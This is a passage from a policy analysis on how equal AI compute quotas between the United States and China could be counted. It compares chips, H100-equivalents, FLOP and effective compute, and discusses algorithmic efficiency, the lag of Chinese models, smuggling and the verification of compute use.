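|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | experiments on small models, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 230 language models, pre-training only | 3× |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models on a combined scale | 6× (1–50×) |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | review of earlier estimates | 10× (2–50×) |
| Scher | cheapest model at each score level, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

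### Why the estimates differ

Some of the spread comes from what the researchers counted. The two lowest estimates cover only pre-training, while Ho's best guess of 10× also includes post-training, which has improved a great deal since developers began training models to reason at length before they answer. The estimates also differ in whether they count gains from better data. Ho points out that 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, though the two designs don't look that different. He suspects that much of the gain came from cleaner and more targeted training data. An estimate based on released models includes this gain, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and left it out of their total.

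Scher also measured catch-up progress, his term for how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. Matching a capability is easier than reaching a new one because developers can use distillation, in which they have the existing model answer many questions and train a smaller model on the answers. In an early case that Ho cites, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capability with 3 per cent of the training compute.

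The right rate for a quota therefore depends on its purpose. If the concern is how little compute a state would need to reproduce today's models, the catch-up rate applies. If the concern is the most capable model each state could build with its whole quota, a rate of about 3× to 10× is more suitable, because no better model exists to serve as a teacher.

### Why a lab has no single multiplier

All these rates rest on the assumption that a better method cuts compute by the same factor in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important improvement, the replacement of the LSTM network design by the transformer, saved proportionally more in larger runs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better level, which takes more compute with either design.

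Most other improvements gave about the same small saving at every size. They also overlapped. The savings measured one at a time multiply to 21.7×, but all the improvements together saved only 7.9×. A laggard that lacks several of the leader's techniques may therefore be less far behind than a list of those techniques suggests.

By this account, algorithmic progress since 2012 multiplies the effective compute of a 10¹⁶ FLOP training run by perhaps 20, and that of a 1.3 × 10²² FLOP run by 3,360. The second figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. Ho thinks the argument has merit but calls the extrapolation heroic.

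American and Chinese labs both use transformers, so this advantage no longer separates them. But if the leader has newer methods that also work better at larger sizes, its multiplier over the laggard depends on how large a run the agreement allows. Suppose the multiplier is 2 for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest ceiling anyone has proposed, it would be 16. A low ceiling on each run would then limit both the leader's advantage and the size of the models, while a quota that a state can use on one enormous run would let both grow.

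Historical rates can also overstate a leader's advantage over a current rival. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a lab that trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Its efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to ordinary transformers. The second comparison applies to a laggard that already uses transformers.

### Converting months into a multiplier

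If the FLOP needed for a given capability fall by a factor of r each year, a lab whose methods are some months out of date needs m times as many FLOP as the leader:

m = r^(months ÷ 12)

| Lag in methods | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 3.8 | 10.9 |
| 9 months | 2.3 | 5.6 | 21.6 |
| 14 months | 3.6 | 14.7 | 119 |

With a lag of seven months, an equal quota would be worth about half as much to the lagging lab as to the leader at the slowest of these rates, and less than a tenth as much at the fastest. The result depends more on which rate is used than on a few months' difference in the lag.

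### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The lag is shortest just after a strong Chinese release and grows until the next one, so a single measurement can be misleading.

In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, including mathematics and cyber security. Two were unpublished, so DeepSeek could not have trained on their questions. The US government has a stake in the result, but CAISI's estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

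Epoch AI found a shorter lag when it compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The open-weight models were four months behind on average from January to May 2026. The best open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, but this is not quite a comparison between countries. The average difference was 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gain 14 points a year, so an 8-point gain would take about seven months. The measured lag can be shorter than this when the leading models have recently made a jump.

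News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 per cent for June, down from 9 per cent in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, puts the gap at around 3 per cent by October. These figures are compatible with a lag of many months, because only the hardest questions are left near the top of a benchmark and the last few per cent can take a long time to close.

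The gap also depends on the task. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But K3 was far behind the leading American models when CAISI and its British counterpart tested it on breaking into software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

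The best-supported estimate of the overall lag in 2026 is seven or eight months, though four is possible. The lag may be growing again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### How much of the lag comes from algorithms?

A Chinese model can be seven months behind because its developer had worse methods, fewer chips or poorer data, or waited longer to release it. The formula above requires the lag due to methods alone, which nobody has measured.

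The equation from Ho and colleagues shows how much this matters. On their scale, the best models improve by 0.55 a year, or 0.32 in seven months. With k = 0.168, a difference of 0.32 is worth a factor of e^(0.32 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.8, in effective compute. This factor combines the difference in FLOP with the difference in efficiency:

leader's FLOP ÷ laggard's FLOP × efficiency multiplier ≈ 6.8

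If both labs used the same number of FLOP, the whole factor of 6.8 comes from better methods and data. If the leader used five times as many, the multiplier is about 1.4. At ten times as many, it is 0.7, which means the lab with the weaker model is more efficient.

At Ho and colleagues' rate of 6× a year, the conversion formula gives a multiplier of 2.8 for a seven-month lag. This is correct only if the laggard is seven months behind in compute as well as in methods, which means the leader used 2.4 times as many FLOP, the growth in leading models' compute over seven months by the same estimates. If export controls have held back Chinese compute more than Chinese methods, the formula overstates the multiplier.

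### Has scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient?

Bloomberg Intelligence describes American labs as using plenty of Nvidia chips to push performance as far as possible, and Chinese firms as taking a leaner approach.

The main evidence comes from DeepSeek, because it publishes enough for outsiders to estimate its compute. It trained V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while Meta had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier. V3 was at least as good on most tests, which suggests that DeepSeek got more than 10 times as much from each unit of compute. But Meta is a weak standard for American efficiency. A critic of Scher's estimate says Llama 3.1 and Grok 3 are widely seen as models whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for poor methods.

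A fairer comparison is with OpenAI, which released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In Scher's data, that model passed 60 points on the index with about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Eight weeks later, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached 65.9 points with 3.8 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek got a slightly better result with about 22 per cent less compute, but progress of 10× a year would by itself reduce the compute needed by almost 30 per cent in eight weeks. By this comparison, the two labs are about equally efficient. However, gpt-oss-120b was not OpenAI's best model, and both companies may have used larger models to help train these ones.

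The compute of the leading American models also seems to support the view that Chinese labs are efficient. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) implies that frontier models in 2025 took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, about 3 to 26 times as much as V3.2-Exp. A difference at the upper end of this range would more than explain a seven-month lag, even if Chinese labs' methods were no worse.

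Distillation weakens this argument. A count of DeepSeek's training FLOP leaves out the compute another company used to train the teacher model. If a Chinese lab trains on answers from an American model, some of its apparent efficiency comes from American compute. Ho thinks distillation may help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months and with less compute, but he adds that it isn't the only reason Chinese labs keep up. The Decoder suggests it could also explain K3's uneven results. A student model learns the tasks on which it has seen the teacher's answers, and may do worse on others.

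American labs also keep many of their methods secret, but they can adopt anything useful in DeepSeek's papers. The best American methods are therefore unlikely to be much less efficient than the Chinese ones, even if American labs have less need to save compute because they have more chips.

Chinese labs don't always economize on compute when they have an alternative. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and is by far the largest open-weight model. CAISI found V4 cheaper to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, but the price of using a model depends on inference costs and profit margins, so it is weak evidence of how many FLOP went into training it.

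For the best labs on each side, a multiplier between 1 and 4 fits this evidence, and 2 is a reasonable guess. The multiplier would be near 1 if most of the lag comes from a shortage of chips, and near 4 if the lag in methods is seven months and progress is 10× a year. The Chinese labs' disadvantage could be larger without access to American models as teachers.

### How methods spread between labs

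A leader's advantage lasts only until others learn its methods. Barnett catalogued 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had developed five of them itself and could read about the other 12, which came from elsewhere. Barnett suspects that five is an overestimate, since companies tend to cite their own work.

Open-weight models spread more know-how than papers do. Anyone who downloads one can examine its design, continue training it or use its outputs to train another model, without the developer's permission. At present this helps American labs at least as much as Chinese ones, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

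Staff who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, including which ideas failed. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI, so a few moves between leading labs could spread a lot of this knowledge. Rivals also learn from an announcement alone that a new capability is possible and worth trying to copy.

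A quota could narrow all of these channels. If states can't buy more compute, better methods become more valuable, and their owners have more reason to keep them secret.

### Can a laggard still innovate under a cap?

New methods come from experiments, which also take compute. Barnett estimated how much compute went into developing 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The inventors of the transformer used a single machine with eight chips that were much slower than H100s. A quarter of the innovations took almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Some of these still needed many chips at once for a short test.

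A state with a quota of 100,000 H100-equivalents could therefore run thousands of such experiments at once. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

The study probably understates how much compute innovation takes. Barnett counted the experiments in published papers, which leave out most failed attempts, and had no access to the secret methods of the leading American labs. The FLOP behind a typical innovation have also risen by about 2.5× a year. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 (not counting those that need almost no compute) will take 10²⁴ FLOP, which is as much as MIRI's draft treaty would allow for a whole training run.

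Finding an idea also takes less compute than testing whether it works in a large model. Scher notes that many ideas do well in small experiments and fail in larger ones. Conversely, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable methods show their full benefit only at scale, a lab that can run only small tests may discard them. Under a quota, every large test takes compute that the state could have used to train its best model.

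This burden falls mainly on the leader, which has to find out for itself what works. If a laggard can learn which methods the leader adopted, it can skip many failed experiments, and equal caps would tend to shrink the multiplier over time. If the leader keeps its methods secret, the laggard has to do the same search within the same quota, and its less efficient methods leave it less compute to spare. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. The leader would then have better researchers as well as better methods, and the multiplier could grow even though both sides had the same number of chips.

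## What do two equal quotas amount to once both gaps are counted?

Suppose two states sign an agreement that gives them equal quotas. State A uses Nvidia B300s and has the best training methods. State B uses Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, and its methods are seven months out of date. A's advantage, measured in effective compute, is a product:

A's advantage = peak-speed ratio × utilisation ratio × efficiency multiplier

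The inputs in this example are illustrative. A B300 has 6.75 times the peak speed of a 950DT in FP4 and about 4.8 times in FP8. State A achieves 40 per cent of its chips' peak speed and State B achieves 30 per cent. The resulting ratio of 1.33 fits the published training runs on both companies' chips. The multiplier for better methods is 1.9 if methods improve by 3× a year and 10.9 if they improve by 60× a year.

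### The same quota in four units

If each state may own 100,000 chips, A keeps its whole advantage. It gets about 17 times as much effective compute as B in FP4 (6.75 × 1.33 × 1.9) and about 12 times as much in FP8.

If each state may own 100,000 H100-equivalents, A can have 40,000 B300s and B about 191,000 950DTs. Their peak speeds are then equal, but A would still do about 1.33 times as much computation in a 100-day run with 16-bit numbers (about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 2.6 × 10²⁶ for B). A's better methods multiply this by 1.9, so its overall advantage falls to 2.5. If both states used FP4, A's advantage would be 3.5, because B300s are about 1.4 times as fast per H100-equivalent as 950DTs in that format.

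If each state may use 10²⁶ FLOP a year, only the difference in methods remains, so A's advantage is 1.9.

Under a quota measured in effective compute, B could use 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for every 10²⁶ that A uses, and both should reach the same capability. This works only if negotiators know the multiplier. If they assumed 10.9 and the true figure was 1.9, B would end up with 5.7 times as much effective compute as A. The opposite mistake would leave A ahead by the same factor.

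| Quota counted in | Differences that remain | A's advantage (multiplier 1.9) | A's advantage (multiplier 10.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, working in FP4 | speed, utilisation, methods | 17 | 98 |
| Chips, working in FP8 | speed, utilisation, methods | 12 | 70 |
| H100-equivalents | utilisation, methods | 2.5 | 14.5 |
| FLOP used | methods | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| Effective compute | none, if the multiplier is right | 1 | 1 |

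### Converting the advantage into months

A's lead in months is the time B would need to reach the capability that A has now. Under a fixed quota B can't add compute, so it can catch up only by improving its methods:

months of lead = 12 × ln(A's advantage) ÷ ln(yearly fall in FLOP needed)

| Quota counted in | Lead if methods improve 3× a year | Lead if methods improve 60× a year |
|---|---|---|
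| Chips, working in FP4 | 31 months | 13 months |
| Chips, working in FP8 | 27 months | 12 months |
| H100-equivalents | 10 months | 8 months |
| FLOP used | 7 months | 7 months |
| Effective compute | 0 | 0 |

The rate at which methods improve greatly affects A's advantage expressed as a multiple, but it makes little difference to A's lead in months unless the quota counts chips. A seven-month lag in methods is seven months however fast methods improve. The rate only affects how long B needs to make up for its hardware. B needs about three months to make up for its lower utilisation if methods improve by 3× a year, and less than one month if they improve by 60× a year.

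Without a cap, B could also catch up by using more compute. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at 4.2× a year since 2018. If methods also improve by 3× a year, effective compute grows by 12.6× a year, and a 2.5× advantage amounts to a lead of about four months, instead of ten if only methods improved. A fixed quota therefore makes a given advantage last longer.

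### Which input matters most?

The choice of unit has the largest effect at the lower multiplier, but the negotiators make that choice. The other inputs are uncertain facts about the two states. The next table changes these facts one at a time under a quota in H100-equivalents, starting from a multiplier of 1.9.

| Input | Range | A's advantage | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's utilisation | 40% to 20% | 1.9 to 3.8 | 7 to 15 |
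| B's lag in methods | 4 to 14 months | 1.9 to 4.8 | 7 to 17 |
| Yearly progress in methods | 3× to 60× | 2.5 to 14.5 | 10 to 8 |
| Number format | FP8 to FP4 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 10 to 14 |

The size of A's advantage depends mostly on the rate of progress, and its duration mostly on the length of the lag. The two also compound, so a lag of 14 months with progress of 60× a year would give A an advantage of almost 160×.

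Such extreme results are unlikely, because 60× is a rate for catching up with existing models and the measured lag also reflects Chinese labs' smaller supply of chips. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a seven-month lag corresponds to a factor of about 6.8 in effective compute. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. If their training runs differ by the same factor, better methods account for the remaining factor of 1.9. This happens to match the lower multiplier, although a lab's total compute is only a rough guide to how much it uses for one model.

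If the multiplier is between 1 and 4 and the per-unit gap is between 1 and 2, A's advantage under a quota in H100-equivalents would be between 1 and 8, probably a little under 3.

### Time, electricity and money under a FLOP limit

A limit on FLOP used gives both states the same amount of arithmetic, but B needs more chip time to do it. Suppose each state has 100,000 chips and wants to do a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in FP8. A finishes in 58 days, while B takes 373, by which time the methods it started with are a year older. If the agreement limits the size of each run but not the number of runs, A can do six in the time B takes to do one.

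B would need about 645,000 chips to also finish in 58 days. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for a 950DT, compared with $40,000 for a B300, so B would pay $12.9 billion for its chips and A would pay $4 billion.

B would also use about three times as much electricity. Huawei hasn't published a power figure for the 950DT, but its sister chip, the 950PR, draws slightly less than 600 watts. If the 950DT draws 600 watts, B's chips would use about 540 gigawatt-hours for the run and A's about 170. China can probably supply the power. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a building boom in Chinese power generation that could help narrow the gap in AI. But electricity can't replace chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s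 compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's flagship site has up to 286 megawatts for AI equipment but only about 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

The cost difference in the example is larger than the one Chinese companies face today. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that export controls have made compute about 60 per cent more expensive for them. One likely reason the real difference is smaller is that they also own Nvidia chips and rent others abroad, rather than relying entirely on Ascends.

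### What if A's methods leak?

If B learns all of A's methods, the multiplier falls to 1. A's advantage then disappears under a limit on FLOP used and falls to 1.33 under a quota in H100-equivalents, but is still 6.4 in FP8 under a quota in chips. A quota in effective compute would put B ahead, because B would keep its larger FLOP allowance until the parties agreed on a new multiplier.

If A's trained model leaks, B gets A's capability without a training run, and only a limit on inference would still restrain B. Parrack argues that the American lead can't be relied on while China could steal or distil American models or copy the methods behind them.

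The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, argues that the size of the US lead in 2028 will depend on Chinese labs' access to chips and on whether the United States stops distillation. Such extraction may therefore be why B lags by only seven months. If A stopped it and the lag grew to the nine months that Ahmed reports as possible, A's advantage under a quota in H100-equivalents would rise from 2.5 to 3.

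### What if B buys Nvidia chips?

If B replaces its Ascends with B300s and runs them as well as A does, A's advantage is a factor of 1.9 whether the quota counts chips, H100-equivalents or FLOP used. Under a quota in chips, the switch gives B 6.4 times as much FP8 work from the same quota. Under a quota in H100-equivalents, B gets a third more, and under a limit on FLOP used, it saves only time, electricity and money. A quota in chips would therefore give B by far the strongest reason to smuggle.

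Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had already brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China.

B could also buy older Nvidia chips legally if A allowed it. In January 2026 the United States issued rules that let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells at home. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, calculated that this could allow sales of as many as 2 million chips. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so a B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as either. If B filled a quota in chips with H200s, A's advantage would be about 4.8-fold, compared with 12-fold if B used Ascends. Nanos and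 colleagues report that the United States has since adopted new restrictions.

### What if most compute goes to inference?

The example so far covers training, where arithmetic is usually the limit. Epoch AI considers H100-equivalents most accurate for this use. In inference, memory bandwidth is often the limit. When it is, A's hardware advantage under a quota in chips falls to a factor of 2, because a B300 has only twice the bandwidth of a 950DT. Under a quota in H100-equivalents, B has 2.4 times as much bandwidth as A and could serve more users with models of the same size, if its software is good enough. A's better methods would still let it give each user a more capable model or get the same quality from a smaller one.

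A limit that counts only training FLOP leaves inference unrestricted. Each state could then run as many copies of its models as its chips allow, so the state with more chips would keep its full advantage in inference.

### How unequal is compute today?

This advantage is large between the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent within Epoch AI's margin of error. McGuire, writing before the year began, also estimated about 4 per cent for 2026, using assumptions deliberately generous to Huawei, and expected 2 per cent in 2027. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as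 much compute as China from chips made in 2026 if it exported none and nobody smuggled any, depending on whether the speed of Nvidia's chips is counted in FP8 or FP4.

The gap in installed compute is smaller, because China also has Nvidia chips that it bought before the controls or smuggled in. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and Parrack uses 9 to 1. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* gives about 7 to 1.

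Much of the disagreement is about which chips count as Chinese. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned more than 70 per cent. That ratio of almost 14 to 1 leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world total, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Even if the United States had all the rest, the ratio would be only about 6 to 1.

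Rented chips make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's figure. An agreement would have to settle whether a rented chip counts towards the quota of the owner's state or the user's. If it counts for the owner, B could fill its own quota and then rent more chips.

Counting in H100-equivalents also understates China's inference capacity. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents but have as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s.

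### How equal quotas would change the balance

The United States has 9 to 12 times as much installed compute as China, and equal quotas in H100-equivalents would remove that gap. China would still get less from each unit, as it does now. Equal quotas would leave China relatively worse off than today only if its disadvantage per unit became 9 to 12 times as large as it is now. If the quota equalled China's present stock, the United States would have to give up or switch off about nine-tenths of its chips.

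The effect on the best models would be smaller, because no lab has a whole country's compute. American chips are spread across more large developers, which is why Parrack's ratio between leading labs is 3.5 while the national ratio is 9. If both countries had equal quotas and divided them among their labs as they do now, the leading Chinese lab would have about 2.6 times the compute of the leading American one. That would roughly cancel A's advantage of 2.5 in the example. The United States could respond by giving more of its quota to a single lab, and China could do the same.

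More compute would also speed up Chinese labs' research. Parrack estimates that, at equal AI capability, the American lab's 3.5-fold compute advantage makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can run more experiments at once and use more AI systems to help them. Equal compute would remove this advantage, but not any that A gets from having better AI researchers.

All of this assumes that China could fill its quota. If the limit were 1 million H100-equivalents each, both countries would have more than enough chips. If it were 10 million, the United States could fill its quota, but China could use only 2.8 million by ChinaTalk's estimate. The United States would then have 3.6 times as much compute, before counting any difference in utilisation or methods. At its 2026 rate of production, Huawei would need about eight years to supply the remaining 7.2 million.

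## Could the unit measure delivered performance or capability instead?

A quota in H100-equivalents ignores differences in utilisation and training methods, which together gave State A its 2.5-fold advantage in the example. Negotiators could try to correct for these differences in the unit by giving each type of chip a fixed weight, measuring how fast chips do an agreed task, or measuring how good a model each state can train with a given number of FLOP. A unit that corrects for more of the inequality depends more on tests whose results the tested state can influence.

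### Fixed weights for types of chip

Export controls on computers already use fixed weights. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed in December 2005 to rate computers by Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), from the office that runs American export controls, has the formula:

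APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is each processor's peak speed in trillions of 64-bit operations per second, and W is its weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops.

The guide works through several examples, including two supercomputers from the American company Cray:

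| | Cray X1E | Cray XT3 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of processor | vector | non-vector |
| Processors | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Clock speed (billion cycles per second) | 1.13 | 2.6 |
| Operations per cycle | 16 | 2 |
| Total peak speed (trillion operations per second) | 18.5 | 21.3 |
| Weight | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| APP (weighted teraflops) | 16.6 | 6.4 |

The XT3 has the higher peak speed, but the X1E counts for 2.6 times as much. The weights roughly correct for utilisation, because vector machines came closer to their peak speed on the scientific work that concerned the regulators. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) acknowledges that efficiency varied widely between machines and calls the 0.3 weight for non-vector machines a rough approximation. A well-tuned non-vector machine gets the same weight as a badly tuned one.

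The regulators accepted this crudeness because they wanted a rating that was simple to compute, independent of software and open to government audit. An exporter can usually calculate the rating from a public data sheet without running any test. An earlier formula had sometimes required secret design details, and even then experts disagreed about the answer.

AMD (2026) still publishes APP ratings for its server chips, and outsiders can check them against the chips' data sheets. For example, AMD's list gives the eight-core EPYC 7262 the same rating as the 64-core EPYC 7702, but the data sheets show that the smaller chip's rating should be about an eighth of that.

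A manufacturer can design chips around the definitions, though it can't easily distort the arithmetic. To count as a vector processor, a chip must have at least eight registers that each hold at least 64 numbers. A chip with slightly smaller registers gets a weight of 0.3, so it counts for a third as much as a vector processor. Nvidia designed the H20 around export thresholds in much the same way.

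APP itself would not work as a unit for AI. It counts only 64-bit arithmetic, while AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. It also doesn't add up servers connected by an ordinary network such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, so a cluster of any size has the rating of its fastest server. Many AI clusters use these networks.

### What weights could do for AI chips

An agreement could apply the same method to H100-equivalents. If Ascends had a weight of 0.75 and Nvidia chips a weight of 1, a quota of 100,000 units would allow 100,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips or 133,000 of Ascends. These weights would cancel the difference in utilisation in the example, where State A achieves 40 per cent and State B 30 per cent.

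The weight would be wrong if the per-unit gap differed from the one it assumes. For training on 910Cs, the evidence is consistent with a gap anywhere between 1 and 2. With a weight of 0.75, a state with 910Cs would get a third more work than its rival from an equal quota if the gap were 1, and a third less if it were 2. Either error is small compared with the 12-fold advantage A would have under a quota in chips.

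Weights could also take account of memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered formulas that included the bandwidth of memory and of links between processors, but rejected them because they were hard to define or required more secret data from manufacturers. Memory would be easier to include today, because makers of AI chips publish its bandwidth. One possible rule is to compare a chip with the H100 in both peak speed and memory bandwidth, and count whichever ratio is higher:

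| Chip | Speed relative to H100 | Memory bandwidth relative to H100 | Units under this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.52 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

States could then no longer fill their quotas with chips like the H20, which have low rated speeds but are very good at inference. But the rule would be unfair to a state that wants to train models on 950DTs, because the extra bandwidth is of little use in training. With a quota of 100,000 units, State B could own only 84,000 950DTs instead of 191,000, and State A's advantage in training would rise from a factor of 2.5 to almost 6. A single weight therefore can't be right for both training and inference, and separate weights would require inspectors to know what each chip is doing.

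### Speed on an agreed task

Instead of estimating utilisation, an agreement could measure how fast each state's chips do a reference workload, meaning a standard task that is the same for everyone:

units per chip = speed of the chip on the task ÷ speed of an H100 on the same task

The best-known tests of this kind are MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. In its training tests, participants train a specified model to a set level of quality, and the score is the time this takes. In its inference tests, the score is usually the number of requests a system handles per second. Participants in the "closed" division must all use equivalent models, so differences in score come from the hardware and the software that runs it.

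The participants, mostly chipmakers, server makers and cloud companies, tune this software themselves by rewriting kernels, choosing number formats and deciding how to split the model across the chips. Customers compare the scores, so participants try hard to get good ones. Participants also review each other's submissions for illegitimate shortcuts.

A quota would reverse this incentive, because a state could own more chips if each one scored poorly. The Shenzhen engineers almost tripled their utilisation on 910Cs by reworking the software. If inspectors had set the chip's value before that work, China could have owned almost three times as many 910Cs as the later value would allow, and then installed the better software. Inspectors would find it hard to prove bad faith, because a team that withholds an optimisation looks the same as one that hasn't thought of it.

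The parties could let a neutral team tune the software, or count the best score that anyone has achieved on a chip. APP similarly rates a computer with several modes of operation by its highest-rated mode. But Huawei knows its chips far better than any outsider, and a neutral team would need much of that knowledge to get a good score. Huawei's commercial interests might help more, because it wants to sell Ascends and a poor public score would put off customers. The Chinese government could still tell it to accept the lost sales.

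Even honest scores go out of date quickly. New software for Nvidia's B200, for example, raised output per megawatt about 1.7-fold in six weeks. If inspectors repeated the test after each release, a speed gain of this size would force an owner already at its quota to switch off about 40 per cent of its chips, which would discourage owners from improving their software. If inspectors never repeated the test, the score would become a fixed weight based on old software.

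States would also disagree about which task to test. By the earlier inference calculation, Huawei's 950DTs would count for more than twice as much in a test with 64 users per chip as in one with 1,000. A test on a few dozen chips would miss the failures and network delays that slow down a run on 100,000.

### Counting operations as chips perform them

A limit on FLOP used corrects for differences in utilisation without a speed test. Nobody gains by tuning software badly, because the same work just takes longer.

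The difficulty is counting the FLOP reliably. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are accessible through the chip's firmware. Counters that could resist tampering by a state don't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use after another four years. None of the European, American or British rules that Ansari examined came with an independent technical check on the compute developers report.

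*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method that relies less on new chips. Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors repeat a sample of this work to check the register. The operator must then show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The inspectors would need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart consider hard to achieve.

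A FLOP count would still include some arithmetic that doesn't improve the model. For example, developers who are short of memory often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Both calculations would count toward the quota, so a state whose chips have less memory would get slightly less training from the same quota.

### How AI companies have used effective compute

None of these units corrects for differences in training methods. A unit of effective compute would, and two leading American AI companies have used effective compute in their safety policies. Anthropic's original 2023 policy, as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, required the company to test a model for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than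 doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective compute rises by a factor of K when a new model improves on relevant tasks as much as the old one would have with K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to track this during pre-training with a weighted mix of tests in areas such as coding and science, but called the measurement an open research question. It had no such measure for improvements made after pre-training, so it measured them in calendar time and treated six months' worth as a reason for new tests.

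An earlier attempt to make predictions from effective compute had already run into trouble. The 2023 policy required tests to show whether a model would still be safe after sixfold more scaling. Anthropic (2026) includes an October 2024 note in which the company admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this safety buffer, because its techniques could not predict it with confidence.

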